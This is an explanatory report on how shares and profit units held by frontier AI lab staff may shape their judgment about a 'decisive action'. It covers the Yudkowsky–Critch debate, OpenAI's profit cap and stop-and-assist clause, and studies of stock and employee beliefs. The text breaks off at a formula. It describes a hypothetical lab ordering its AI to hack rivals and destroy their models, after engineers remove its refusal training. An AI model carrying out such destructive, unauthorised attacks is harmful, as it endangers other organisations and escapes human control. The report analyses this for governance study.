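# Employee equity in frontier AI labs and staff judgment about decisive action

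## Lab shares, decisive action and the staff it would need

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI models. They pay their engineers and researchers partly in equity, meaning shares, options or other units whose value follows the company's. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary from early 2025 by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, put the pay packages of standout researchers at $5 million a year or more. In June 2026 the newspaper Dawn reported that a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company had filed confidentially to list its shares on the US stock market.

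These employees also do the work that any large decision by their company depends on. Some writers on AI risk have argued that a lab might one day have to take a drastic step on everyone's behalf, such as stopping its rivals from building a dangerous system. Most of the literature calls such a step a "pivotal act"; this report calls it decisive action. Staff would have to carry it out or refuse to, and their shares would rise or fall with the result. Anyone who hopes for or fears such a step has reason to ask whether the shares affect how staff would judge it.

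### The case for one lab stopping the others

A lab might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and trust it to follow instructions. If the lab's rivals were some months behind and less careful, it could tell the system to break into their computers and destroy the models in training there, so that nobody else could build an AGI that escapes human control.

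Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known argument for acts on this scale in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that one company's restraint would not prevent AGI, because chips and published algorithms are everywhere. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Building a system weak enough to be safe would not help, in his view, because somebody else would build a strong one a few months later. The first lab would therefore have to use its AI for a single task large enough to prevent that, and a system weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could not do it. His example, which he did not advocate, was burning every GPU, the type of chip on which companies train AI. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required, and he thought that no lab was on course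 to build a system it could trust with such a task.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, had objected to such plans some weeks earlier in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), after hearing dozens of people argue for them. He criticised labs that intend to shut down all other AGI projects by force, whether through hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, mass media campaigns or threats. He thought much of the trouble starts with hiring, years before the act, because the lab needs people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world.

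Critch predicted that such people would struggle to cooperate in good faith with outside institutions and would come to distrust one another. As the team grows and members leave for other companies, the sense of "us" weakens, and a new hire with ordinary opinions starts to look like a possible defector from the plan. If the team gets a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it before competitors can shut them down or defend themselves, and managers will find rash acts hard to stop. Departing staff would also tell other labs about the plan, and people there would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder.

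These are predictions about how organisations behave. Critch had no example of a lab that had tried this approach, and he wrote with some relief that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to hold the pivotal-act view. He also did not discuss pay, although it bears on his prediction about distrust. Shares would give even a quarrelsome team a common financial interest in the disappearance of the lab's competitors.

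Critch wanted humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AGI companies planning it. He thought a lab could instead show its most alarming capabilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to bring in regulation. One commenter replied that people who favour pivotal acts mostly do so because they doubt that any outside institution will listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Whether outside institutions would listen is probably the central disagreement. Critch's answer to Yudkowsky, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposed that several states and companies each carry out a part of the change. It also warned that developers who will violate other people's property for the greater good might sneak out with a thumb drive and deploy an AGI against their own chief executive. Yudkowsky responded in the comments that the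 shared process sounded milder only because Critch had left it vague. He asked who would run the monitoring and what violence would be used against countries that refused it.

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, rejected the idea on other grounds in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that a trustworthy AI could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as better safety research and convincing demonstrations of the risk. He also argued that a lab powerful enough to restrict the world's computers could use that power to dictate a new world order, so existing states would correctly see the lab as a threat to their existence.

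More recent proposals would have governments take the drastic step. Yudkowsky's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has drafted a treaty for the United States and China. Under the treaty, described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the two countries would ban training above a set amount of computation and move every cluster larger than 16 high-end chips, about $500,000 of hardware, into monitored facilities. As a last resort, they could strike a site that was building superintelligence. In a June 2026 post quoted by Dawn, Anthropic argued that one lab could pause at once but would achieve much less than several labs pausing by agreement, because a lone pause would mainly change which lab was ahead. Under either approach, leaders may still lose hope of an agreement, as Critch's commenter described, and act on their own.

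### What staff would do

Before the imagined lab carries out its leaders' order, somebody has to judge whether the rival's model is as dangerous as the leaders believe and whether the lab's own AI will do what they ask and nothing more. The researchers who run the tests know most about both questions, and a mistake on either would make an action meant to prevent harm an unjustified attack. Where several labs could each act alone, the one most optimistic about the outcome is likely to act first, a problem that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

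Engineers would then have to connect the model to the right networks, undo the training that makes it refuse to hack, and write software to distinguish a target from a hospital. Other people would start the system, watch it, and decide whether to stop it if something unexpected happened. An AI capable of decisive action could do much of this work itself, so the leaders may need the consent of relatively few people.

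The few employees needed for a decisive action can refuse to take part. This is part of the staff check, the power of employees to stop a decision by refusing to work on it, objecting, leaving or telling outsiders. The check is stronger when employees are harder to replace. The Brookings commentary quotes one technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and concludes that a small committed group can influence development. It also acknowledges that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, that leaders control the budgets, and that others replace people who resign in protest. Replacement may weaken the check less in a decisive action than in an ordinary dispute over a product, because a lab that has to move before its rivals catch up cannot spend six months recruiting.

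Staff can also tell outsiders. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes whistleblowing as including reports to a government, a newspaper or somebody inside the company. The danger reported need not be illegal, which matters here because a plan to sabotage a rival may break no law until someone acts on it. An employee who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or their old job back. California's frontier AI law, SB-53, protects whistleblowers, and Senator Chuck Grassley has introduced a federal bill, according to AIWI, a group that supports people who report concerns from inside AI companies.

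Outsiders depend on these reports because, as *Call on AI Companies Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* points out, many AI risks are visible only to people with internal access. The appeal also notes that three-quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation. That figure covers only people who went on to report outside and succeeded, so it leaves out anyone who raised a concern with a manager, got no answer and let it drop.

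### One grant over four years

A lab employee who refuses to help with decisive action, and leaves over it, could lose shares. Suppose an engineer, Ruth, joins a lab on a grant of 48,000 shares, worth $50 each on the day she starts, or $2.4 million on paper. She owns none of them at first. They vest, meaning they become hers, as she goes on working. Start-ups have traditionally begun with a one-year "cliff", after which the first 25% of the grant vests, according to Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. If Ruth leaves after eleven months, she takes no shares with her. On her first anniversary she receives 12,000, and under her contract another 1,000 vest every month after that.

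Some labs have dropped or shortened the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut the wait from twelve months to six in April 2025 and abolished it that December, and Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change between those dates, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Without a cliff, a new hire starts to earn shares immediately but must still stay for years to collect the whole grant.

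After two years Ruth has 24,000 vested shares, but she can't sell them on a stock exchange. The lab now arranges a tender offer, an organised sale of staff shares at a set price. The offer is open for a limited time and each holder decides whether to accept, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission's glossary entry *Tender Offer*. The buyer is often an outside party rather than the company itself, according to the law firm Orrick's glossary entry *Tender Offer*. Ruth sells 6,000 shares at $200 and receives $1.2 million before tax. She still has 18,000 vested shares, worth $3.6 million at that price, and 24,000 unvested shares, worth $4.8 million. If she resigns that week, she keeps her vested shares but loses the unvested ones.

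At the end of the third year the lab lists on the stock market at $300 a share. Ruth's vested holding is now 30,000 shares, worth $9 million, but she cannot sell any of it because of a lock-up agreement, which bars insiders, including employees, from selling for a period after a listing. Terms vary, but most lock-ups last 180 days, according to the commission's entry *Initial Public Offerings Lockup Agreements*, which also warns that the price may drop as the lock-up nears its end and investors expect many insiders to sell. Suppose that during the lock-up the lab announces a year-long halt to training for safety reasons, and the share price falls by a third. Ruth's vested shares lose $3 million in value, and the lock-up prevents her from selling before the fall.

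The last shares vest at the end of the fourth year, after which she can resign without losing any of this grant. If the company's value falls, she still loses money on every share she holds, whether she stays or leaves. For years, OpenAI's staff held profit participation units (claims on a share of future profits) instead of ordinary shares, but they too stood to gain from the company's success.

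### Interest, belief and conduct

Arguments about lab equity often treat three separate claims as one: that staff have a financial interest in their company's decisions, that this interest changes what they believe, and that it changes what they do. An employee with $9 million in shares could judge the dangers of AI as soberly as any outsider. Even then, she could conclude that her lab was about to do something terrible and keep quiet until her next shares vested.

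Grant letters, tender prices and ownership records can show how large a financial interest staff have, but judging their incentives also requires knowing which way a decision would move the share price. If Ruth's lab disabled its rivals and went on selling its product, her shares might rise sharply. If the lab paused its own training, they would probably fall. If it attacked other companies' computers, governments might react as Christiano expected and close or seize the lab, which could make her shares worthless. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to favour steps that leave their own company ahead and still in business, rather than decisive action as such.

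According to the Brookings commentary, employees have less incentive than their leaders to maximise the value of the stock regardless of the consequences. That may well be true, but the commentary gives no figures, and the comparison with leaders is not very informative, because an engineer with a far smaller stake than the chief executive may still have nearly all her savings in it.

The claim about belief is harder to establish. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, from the University of Texas, suggests that AI scientists may underestimate the danger because they can easily picture what a halt would do to their jobs and money, while the first superintelligence is hard to imagine. This argument draws on general psychology, and nobody at a lab was measured. Finding that lab staff are more optimistic than outsiders would not confirm it, since optimists are more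 likely to join a lab and accept its stock as pay. A proper test would collect anonymous estimates of the danger from people whose stakes differ for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as colleagues who started the same job a few months apart, on either side of a jump in the share price. Estimates from the same person before and after a large share sale would also help, if the researcher allowed for people selling more when they have lost faith in a company.

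Without evidence of that kind, it is easy to read too much into a convenient opinion. Anthropic published its view that one lab pausing alone achieves little the same week it filed confidentially for its stock-market listing. The view suits shareholders, but MIRI, which has no AI products to sell, also treats the race as a problem that calls for joint action. A biased person can also be right. A commenter in the discussion *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) granted that people at AI companies have an incentive to be over-optimistic, but added that if they were really so deluded, their critics should be easily beating them in technical debates.

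Evidence of how equity affects conduct has to come from the choices staff make: who refused a task, spoke up or left, what each of them stood to lose, and what each believed at the time. Employers clearly assume equity has some effect. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI dropped its vesting cliff so that new employees would take risks without fear of being dismissed before their first shares arrived. But that is management's guess about boldness in everyday work, and it is far from showing that an engineer would carry out an order she thought catastrophic.

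The best evidence about equity's influence would come from two people with the same fears but different sums at stake, only one of whom refuses. Such cases are rare. An employee may sign a letter supporting the company out of loyalty to colleagues, fear for her job, belief in the company's plan or concern for its share price, and her motive can't be inferred from the signature. A resignation that forfeits unvested equity is more informative because it shows that a known sum wasn't enough to keep that person. Colleagues who stayed may have done so for the money or because they disagreed with the person who left.

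## 2015–2022: how lab staff came to hold a share of future profits

OpenAI's founders at first planned to pay researchers without giving them a financial interest in what they built. In June 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk that researchers would get a salary and Y Combinator equity. Their upside would then be "uncorrelated to what they build", which Altman thought would remove some of the conflict. The exchange is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. Musk agreed to the plan the same evening, but by November he had doubts, and wrote that Y Combinator stock on top of a nonprofit's salary "muddies the alignment of incentives". Two days later he suggested a cash bonus that staff could convert into stock in Y Combinator or perhaps his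 rocket company, SpaceX, which also would not have tied their pay to OpenAI's success.

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015. Two months later, co-founder Greg Brockman summarised its pay in an email. Members of the founding team earned $275,000 a year and received 0.25% of Y Combinator stock. New hires earned $175,000 plus a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in cash or as stock in Y Combinator or SpaceX. Sam Altman later told a court that he gave early employees some of his own equity interests, worth a multiple of the $3.75 million he had donated, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. None of these holdings would have gained much value if OpenAI beat a rival.

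Competitors paid far more. According to Brockman's email, Google paid one researcher, Ian Goodfellow, $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock a year. Just before the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team. The founders raised every salary by $100,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore such offers. Goodfellow told OpenAI that money was not his main concern, and he joined in 2016. Early staff like him gave up a lot of pay to join, so they are a poor guide to how people hired later, on much better terms, would behave.

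OpenAI, then a nonprofit with salaried staff, ran short of money for computers. In a July 2017 email, its research chief, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware (OpenAI 2024). Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from former employees, lawyers and nonprofit groups, puts total donations to the nonprofit at $130.5 million. In March 2019 the founders therefore set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) described it as a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit and the nonprofit would own everything above it. One stated purpose was to attract staff with "startup-like equity". The company had about 100 employees, who now had a financial stake in what they built.

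### What a profit unit gave its holder

A new employee at the capped-profit company received profit participation units (PPUs), each a claim on a small fraction of OpenAI's future profits. Investors who put money into the for-profit subsidiary held a similar claim on its earnings, according to Sherwood News. OpenAI had about $1 billion of revenue in 2023 and was still losing money, so a unit was worth whatever somebody would pay for the chance of profits many years away.

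The units vested much as Ruth's shares did. Employees did not have to pay anything to use vested units, whereas the holder of a stock option must first buy the share at a fixed price. Aspiriant's *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for employees, lists this among the unusual features of PPUs.

An OpenAI employee might hold valuable units for years without being able to turn them into cash, because she needed a tender offer to sell them and OpenAI decided when to hold one. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* describes a sale that the company began arranging in autumn 2022, while it was negotiating for billions of dollars from Microsoft. OpenAI spent months agreeing terms with the investors who would buy the units, and only some staff could sell.

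The nonprofit's board decided on payouts of profit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and only directors without one could vote when the interests of investors and staff might conflict with the mission. The board may also have had the power to cancel equity. When Musk complained to Altman in October 2022 about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation, Altman texted back that the structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety".

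In theory, directors could have removed the staff's financial interest before asking them to act against it. It is unclear how this would have worked, because OpenAI did not publish the operating agreement that set out the board's powers, and Altman was trying to calm an angry former donor. This power would also have given staff a strong reason to care who sat on the board.

### The profit cap

OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each holder. For the first investors, it was 100 times their investment. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. Later investors accepted lower multiples. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post compiled from public sources, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". The post also cites 2023 press reports that the caps would rise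 by 20% a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. OpenAI had not confirmed the change.

Less is known about the staff's cap. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that binding legal commitments limited the profits of employees as well as investors, but OpenAI did not disclose the employees' multiple. The forum post, which draws on the same sources, says it was unclear how employee equity worked.

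OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it had a cap partly so that it would have no incentive to capture value without bound and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". It was writing about its own shareholders, who included most of its staff. OpenAI abandoned the caps when it restructured in October 2025 and its profit units became ordinary stock (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati, 2025, *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means*).

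### Staff stock at Anthropic and DeepMind

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and gave its staff more conventional equity, with no profit cap. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. In other respects, an early Anthropic engineer was in much the same position as one at OpenAI, with most of her wealth in a single private company and no exchange where she could sell her shares.

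DeepMind's staff had a smaller financial stake in their own lab's success. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and its employees receive stock in Google's parent company, Alphabet. They can sell vested shares on the stock market and invest the money elsewhere. Alphabet's share price also depends on search, advertising and cloud computing, so a breakthrough or a halt at DeepMind would affect it less than it would affect the share price of a company focused on AI.

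### The promise to stop and assist

In April 2018, before its employees held any profit units, OpenAI published a Charter that committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Writers on OpenAI call this the stop-and-assist clause. It is nearly the reverse of the decisive action Yudkowsky described, since the lab would leave the race instead of forcing its rivals out.

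Keeping the promise could have cost the staff most of the value of their equity. Buyers of units were paying for profits that OpenAI might earn in the 2030s, and a company that has given up competing is unlikely to earn them. If OpenAI joined a rival's project and the market value of a unit fell by 90%, an engineer with $8 million in vested units would lose $7.2 million, plus most of the value of her unvested units.

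OpenAI told its staff this openly. In its 2019 announcement, it wrote that it was willing to merge with such a project even if investors got nothing. Every employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake, and the paperwork began with large purple boxes so that nobody would miss this. In a follow-up letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) quoted the operating agreement as putting the mission and the Charter ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". An employee who lost her whole stake this way would have had a weak legal case, but she would still have lost the money, and she would have known beforehand that this could happen.

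The loss was not certain, though, because the other lab might have paid for OpenAI with its own shares, and shares in a company about to build AGI could have been worth more than the units they replaced. Much would have depended on the terms OpenAI's leaders negotiated.

A bigger weakness is that the clause requires somebody to judge whether the rival is "value-aligned" and whether its chance of success has passed 50%. Informed people could disagree about both in good faith, and an employee with $7.2 million at stake has a reason to keep finding fault with the rival. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, so there is no evidence of whether staff would go along with it.

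Some former employees thought the clause mattered a great deal. Anish Tondwalkar, who worked on OpenAI's technical staff until 2024, called it an important assurance and warned that it could "vanish overnight" if OpenAI became an ordinary for-profit company, Newsday reported. The attorneys general of Delaware and California later made the Charter part of their terms for accepting the 2025 restructuring. Under Delaware's terms, the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission (Delaware News, 2025), and the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter. But the clause is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) concludes that it would need to be there to be legally binding on the company.

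*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) is a newer list that does not mention stepping aside and says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) interpreted this to mean that OpenAI would no longer give way to a safer competitor. That probably overstates the change, because the company's commitments to the two states still cover the Charter. Even so, in September 2026 Not for Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the Charter's clause on stepping aside and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

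### What one decision is worth to one engineer

A simple formula gives the size of an employee's financial interest in a decision:

Personal gain = fraction of the company owned × change in the company's expected value

The company's expected value is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. If releasing a model early creates a 10% chance that the company will be worth $200 billion more than it otherwise would be, the release adds $20 billion to the company's expected value.

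The best available figure for the fraction an employee owns is an outside analyst's estimate. Asplund's *OpenAI governance by force* estimated in late 2023 that an OpenAI engineer with two years' service would have about $8 million of PPUs, or about 0.0093% of the company, to sell in a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. A decision that adds $20 billion to OpenAI's expected value would therefore add about $1.9 million to the engineer's stake, a 23% increase.

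The $8 million is a rough guide. Asplund also put the minimum pay of OpenAI's technical staff at $925,000 a year, about a third of it in cash. At that pay, two years of units would have been worth about $1.2 million when granted, so the rest of the $8 million would have to come from larger grants or a steep rise in the units' price. An engineer hired six months before the sale would have had far less.

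She also has unvested units. If she is halfway through a four-year grant, they equal her vested ones, and the same decision is worth about $3.7 million to her in total. She gets the unvested half only if she stays, which gives her a reason to avoid quarrelling with her managers as well as to want the company to grow. US authorities typically treat the proceeds of PPUs as capital gains when the holder sells, according to Aspiriant, while the restricted stock units that OpenAI has granted more recently may count as ordinary income, on which high earners usually pay more tax. If tax takes a third of the gain, she keeps about $2.5 million.

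The profit cap also complicates the calculation. OpenAI did not disclose the staff's cap, so this example uses a cap of ten times the units' value at grant, and a grant made when the company was worth $20 billion. Her vested units could then pay out at most about $18.6 million, a limit they would reach once OpenAI was worth $200 billion. The table compares two decisions that each add $20 billion to OpenAI's expected value. It counts only her vested units, before tax.

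| What the decision creates | Her expected gain with no cap | Her expected gain with a tenfold cap |
|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of being worth $200 billion more | $1.9 million | $1.1 million |
| A 1% chance of being worth $2 trillion more | $1.9 million | $0.1 million |

Without a cap, the employee has the same reason to favour either decision, but with the cap, the long shot at dominating the industry is worth almost nothing to her because nearly all of the winnings would go to the nonprofit. Such a cap would therefore have weakened the staff's financial interest most in the gambles that OpenAI said it was worried about, and dropping the caps in 2025 restored that interest.

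An employee's gain also depends heavily on the employer's size. Alphabet was worth about $1.7 trillion in late 2023, so a $20 billion gain would have been worth about $94,000 to a DeepMind engineer with $8 million of its stock, a twentieth of the figure for her counterpart at OpenAI. AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that Brockman disclosed in court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion when OpenAI's valuation was $852 billion. He would gain about $700 million from a $20 billion increase because he holds about 3.5% of the company.

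### Private gain and shared loss

A common reply is that none of this matters for the largest risks, because shareholders already have every reason to be careful. If their company causes a catastrophe, they will die too and their shares will be worthless.

The reply is right that they would lose, but their own loss is a tiny part of the total. Suppose the decision worth $1.9 million to the engineer also adds one percentage point to the chance that AI kills everyone. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. At that value, the extra risk to her own life costs her $130,000, far less than she stands to gain. For the world, the same percentage point means 80 million expected deaths. A colleague with no shares would run the same risk and gain nothing, so on selfish grounds he would oppose the decision she would support.

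These numbers somewhat understate her reasons for caution. The regulators' figure comes from the small extra pay that people accept for slightly more dangerous jobs, and most people would want far more than that to take a large risk. She may also have children and care about strangers. If she puts ten times the value on her own survival and her family's, the extra risk costs her $1.3 million, which exceeds the after-tax gain of about $1.2 million on her vested units, so she should now oppose it. But if the added risk is a tenth of a percentage point, she should support it again, even though the expected toll is still 8 million people. Fear for her own life would probably stop her from supporting something wildly reckless. It is much less likely to stop her from supporting a long series of decisions that each add a little danger, and it only works if she believes the danger is real.

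A better objection is that the gain isn't purely private. If a lab's AI cures diseases, patients benefit along with shareholders, and under the original caps the nonprofit would have received most of the returns from a very large success. However, patients would benefit whichever company developed the cure, whereas the engineer's shares pay off only if hers does. The gain from beating competitors goes mainly to the winner's owners. The winner's interest and the public's can also coincide, for instance if the leading lab is the most careful one and its lead makes everyone safer. Her shares would then encourage the right decision, but they would give her just as strong an incentive to keep the lead if her lab were careless.

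The stop-and-assist clause reverses the positions, because everyone would share the benefit of helping a rival while staff with equity would bear the financial loss. Suppose that helping a more careful rival would cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving 80 million lives in expectation. Even if the engineer values her family's survival at ten times the regulators' figure, the added safety would be worth $1.3 million to her, while her vested units would lose $7.2 million.

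## Before 2023: what research on company stock had found about employees

Calculations like these measure an engineer's financial interest, but not how it affects her beliefs or actions. Before 2023, most evidence on whether company stock changes what its holders think and do came from studies of ordinary companies and a few experiments on people who did not work at them.

### Options and silence about fraud

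When a company overstates its profits, some of its ordinary employees are likely to notice. Those who hold its stock options profit from the inflated share price and would lose money if anyone reported the fraud. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, examined whether companies use options to keep such employees quiet. They started from shareholder lawsuits alleging financial misreporting (784 of them, according to Posner, 2016). They compared the accused companies' option grants to staff below the executives with grants at other companies, and with the accused companies' own grants in other years.

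CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported that companies accused of misreporting granted their ordinary staff options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at the comparison companies. Fortune (2017) reported a smaller gap of 14%, which may be what remains after allowing for other differences between the companies, and added that grants fell by 32% once the alleged misreporting stopped. Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options on 1.37% of their shares during the alleged misreporting, compared with 2.44%, or 78% more, at those where nobody did.

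Those numbers fit the idea that options discourage employees from reporting fraud, but Call and colleagues could not assign options to companies at random. A company that grants many options may also be growing fast, and its staff may like their managers, know less about the accounts or expect the trouble to pass. Any of these would make whistleblowing less likely. In a discussion published with the study, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial". The lawsuits also leave out frauds that nobody discovered, including any that stayed hidden because employees kept quiet.

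People may also keep quiet because they are afraid of being sacked, whether or not they hold options. Rajgopal pointed to this fear when discussing a scandal at the bank Wells Fargo, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few Whistle-blowers* (2016). Stock can also give its owner a reason to speak up. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions*, a paper about executives, sets out the argument that stopping a fraud before it spirals protects the long-term value of the shares, but also cites research that points the other way. A lab employee might similarly want to stop a reckless plan before it led a government to close the company. But Holderness and colleagues (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, warn that findings about executives may not apply to ordinary staff.

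### Who accepts pay in stock

A survey of employees' opinions cannot show by itself whether stock has changed those opinions. Suppose a lab offers jobs paid partly in stock to 100 engineers, half of them hopeful about its plans and half doubtful. Forty of the hopeful engineers accept, but only ten of the doubtful ones do. Of those who join, 80% are hopeful, compared with 20% of those who decline. The stock has changed nobody's mind, but it has helped determine who joined, an effect economists call selection.

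Now suppose that opinion had no bearing on who accepted. The lab hired 25 hopeful and 25 doubtful engineers, and 15 of the doubters became hopeful after watching their shares rise. The lab also ends up with 40 hopeful engineers out of 50, but through influence rather than selection. The difference matters to anyone who wants sober judgment at the lab. If stock influences people, paying in cash would have kept those 15 engineers doubtful. If it only selects them, buying out everyone's shares would leave opinions as they are, and the lab would have to hire different people. The letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023 and some employees' later decisions not to sell their shares are hard to interpret for the same reason, because prior confidence in the company could explain both.

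Oyer and Schaefer (2004), in *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, asked why companies give options to middle managers, who have little effect on the share price. They took 216 companies where most employees were eligible for options from a 2000 survey, and worked out what would have to be true for each possible reason to make sense.

Oyer and Schaefer found little support for the idea that companies grant options to motivate employees. One company with more than 10,000 employees gave a middle manager options worth $272,000, but these entitled him to only about a millionth of any growth in its value. For the grant to make sense as motivation, he would have to produce an extra $63,500 a year through effort that cost him the equivalent of about two cents. The risk of holding the options cost him the equivalent of $22,600 a year. Oyer and Schaefer thought a company could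 surely find a better way to get so little extra effort.

Selection better explained why companies gave employees stock. Oyer and Schaefer compared each pay package that included options with a cash salary that would cost the company the same. A manager with an ordinary dislike of risk who expected the shares to rise by 10% a year would prefer the cash at three of the four companies they examined in detail. A manager who minded risk less and expected 25% a year would prefer the options at 205 of the 216 companies. A company can therefore spend less on pay by giving stock to people who are already optimistic about it.

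Google seems to have used stock this way on purpose. Its head of human resources, Laszlo Bock, wrote that the company had used the trade-off between stock and salary to screen recruits, reasoning that only risk-seeking, entrepreneurial people would accept a pay cut of $20,000 to $100,000. Cowgill and Zitzewitz quote the passage in *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*.

Oyer and Schaefer's evidence for selection is indirect, because they calculated what employees would need to believe rather than asking them. Their survey also dates from the end of the dot-com boom, and these companies' shares had returned more than 25% in 1999. The grants also made sense as a way to keep staff. At the median company, a manager who left after a good year for the industry would have forfeited options worth about $71,000. This partly undoes selection, because it keeps people who have lost faith in the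 company. Ruth, with $4.8 million unvested after two years, might stay at her lab long after she began to doubt it.

### Optimism at Google

Google's employees held company stock and, from April 2005, could also bet on the company's internal goals. They used play money to buy contracts that paid one unit if, say, a project finished on time, so a price of 0.46 implied a 46% chance. The company turned their winnings into raffle tickets for $10,000 of prizes each quarter, or about $25 to $100 per active trader. Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz studied the bets of 1,463 employees up to September 2007 in *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008).

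On average, the traders overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by about ten percentage points. On questions with only two possible answers, the good outcome traded at an average of 46%, but those bets paid off only about 20% of the time. The optimism appeared only in bets on matters that employees largely controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time, and not in bets on demand for Google's products. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because Google's share price more than tripled over the period.

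This is roughly what we would expect if owning shares made people optimistic, but other findings fit that explanation badly. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, found that new hires were more optimistic than longer-serving colleagues, although Google gave newcomers smaller grants as it grew. The optimism had also almost disappeared by the end of the period, although staff were still receiving stock. Most of the newcomers came straight from university and may have mistaken the company's targets for forecasts until they saw some deadlines missed. People who worked on a project were also more optimistic about it than other traders. They may have been overconfident, or may have wanted to impress managers, who could see the prices on the company intranet's home page.

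Cowgill and Zitzewitz also studied bets at Koch Industries, which has no publicly traded stock, and found almost no bias there. The comparison with Google does not help much, because Koch asked its traders about outside events such as commodity prices, and Google's staff were not optimistic about outside events either.

Google's share price offers a better test because nobody can reliably predict whether a stock will rise tomorrow. Researchers can treat a rise as almost random and compare the same workforce on good days and bad, since employees' reasons for joining do not change overnight. When Google's shares rose by 2%, roughly a typical daily move, the prices of bets on good outcomes rose by 3 to 4 percentage points. The effect disappeared within two days.

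Cowgill and Zitzewitz found similar shifts in other judgments when they looked at Google's records from 2004 to 2008. Employees who answered a satisfaction survey on a day when the shares had risen were slightly happier with the company, and the link was stronger on questions about management's integrity and commitment. Interviewers were harsher on days when the shares rose. A typical rise cut an engineering candidate's chance of passing the round by about 0.8 percentage points, and about 35% of all rounds succeeded. These effects are small, and the survey covered only 14 working days, but the result about integrity is relevant to decisive action because most staff would have to take much of their leaders' case on trust.

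In several of these tests, though not all, employees with larger grants reacted more strongly. Google did not assign grants at random, so the people who received more may have been more excitable to begin with. But they reacted no more than their colleagues to the stock market as a whole, and emotional stability, as measured by a personality test, had no meaningful link to grant size. Still, Cowgill and Zitzewitz acknowledge that they could not show that stock caused the difference without random variation in grants.

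### Assets assigned by chance

Experiments can supply that variation, because people who receive an asset at random differ from everyone else only by chance. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) used this principle in a study of online workers, *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs*. Each participant saw six identical goods and spent about $2 on three of them. Participants knew nothing about the goods at that point, so their choices could not reflect an opinion about quality. Each good had its own fixed but unknown chance of rising in price each round. Over 15 rounds, participants estimated that chance for all six goods, with a $1 bonus for accuracy. The results were the same when the researchers assigned the goods.

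The right answer is easy to calculate. If a participant starts with no idea of the chance, and then sees the price rise *u* times and fall *d* times, her best estimate is:

(*u* + 1) / (*u* + *d* + 2)

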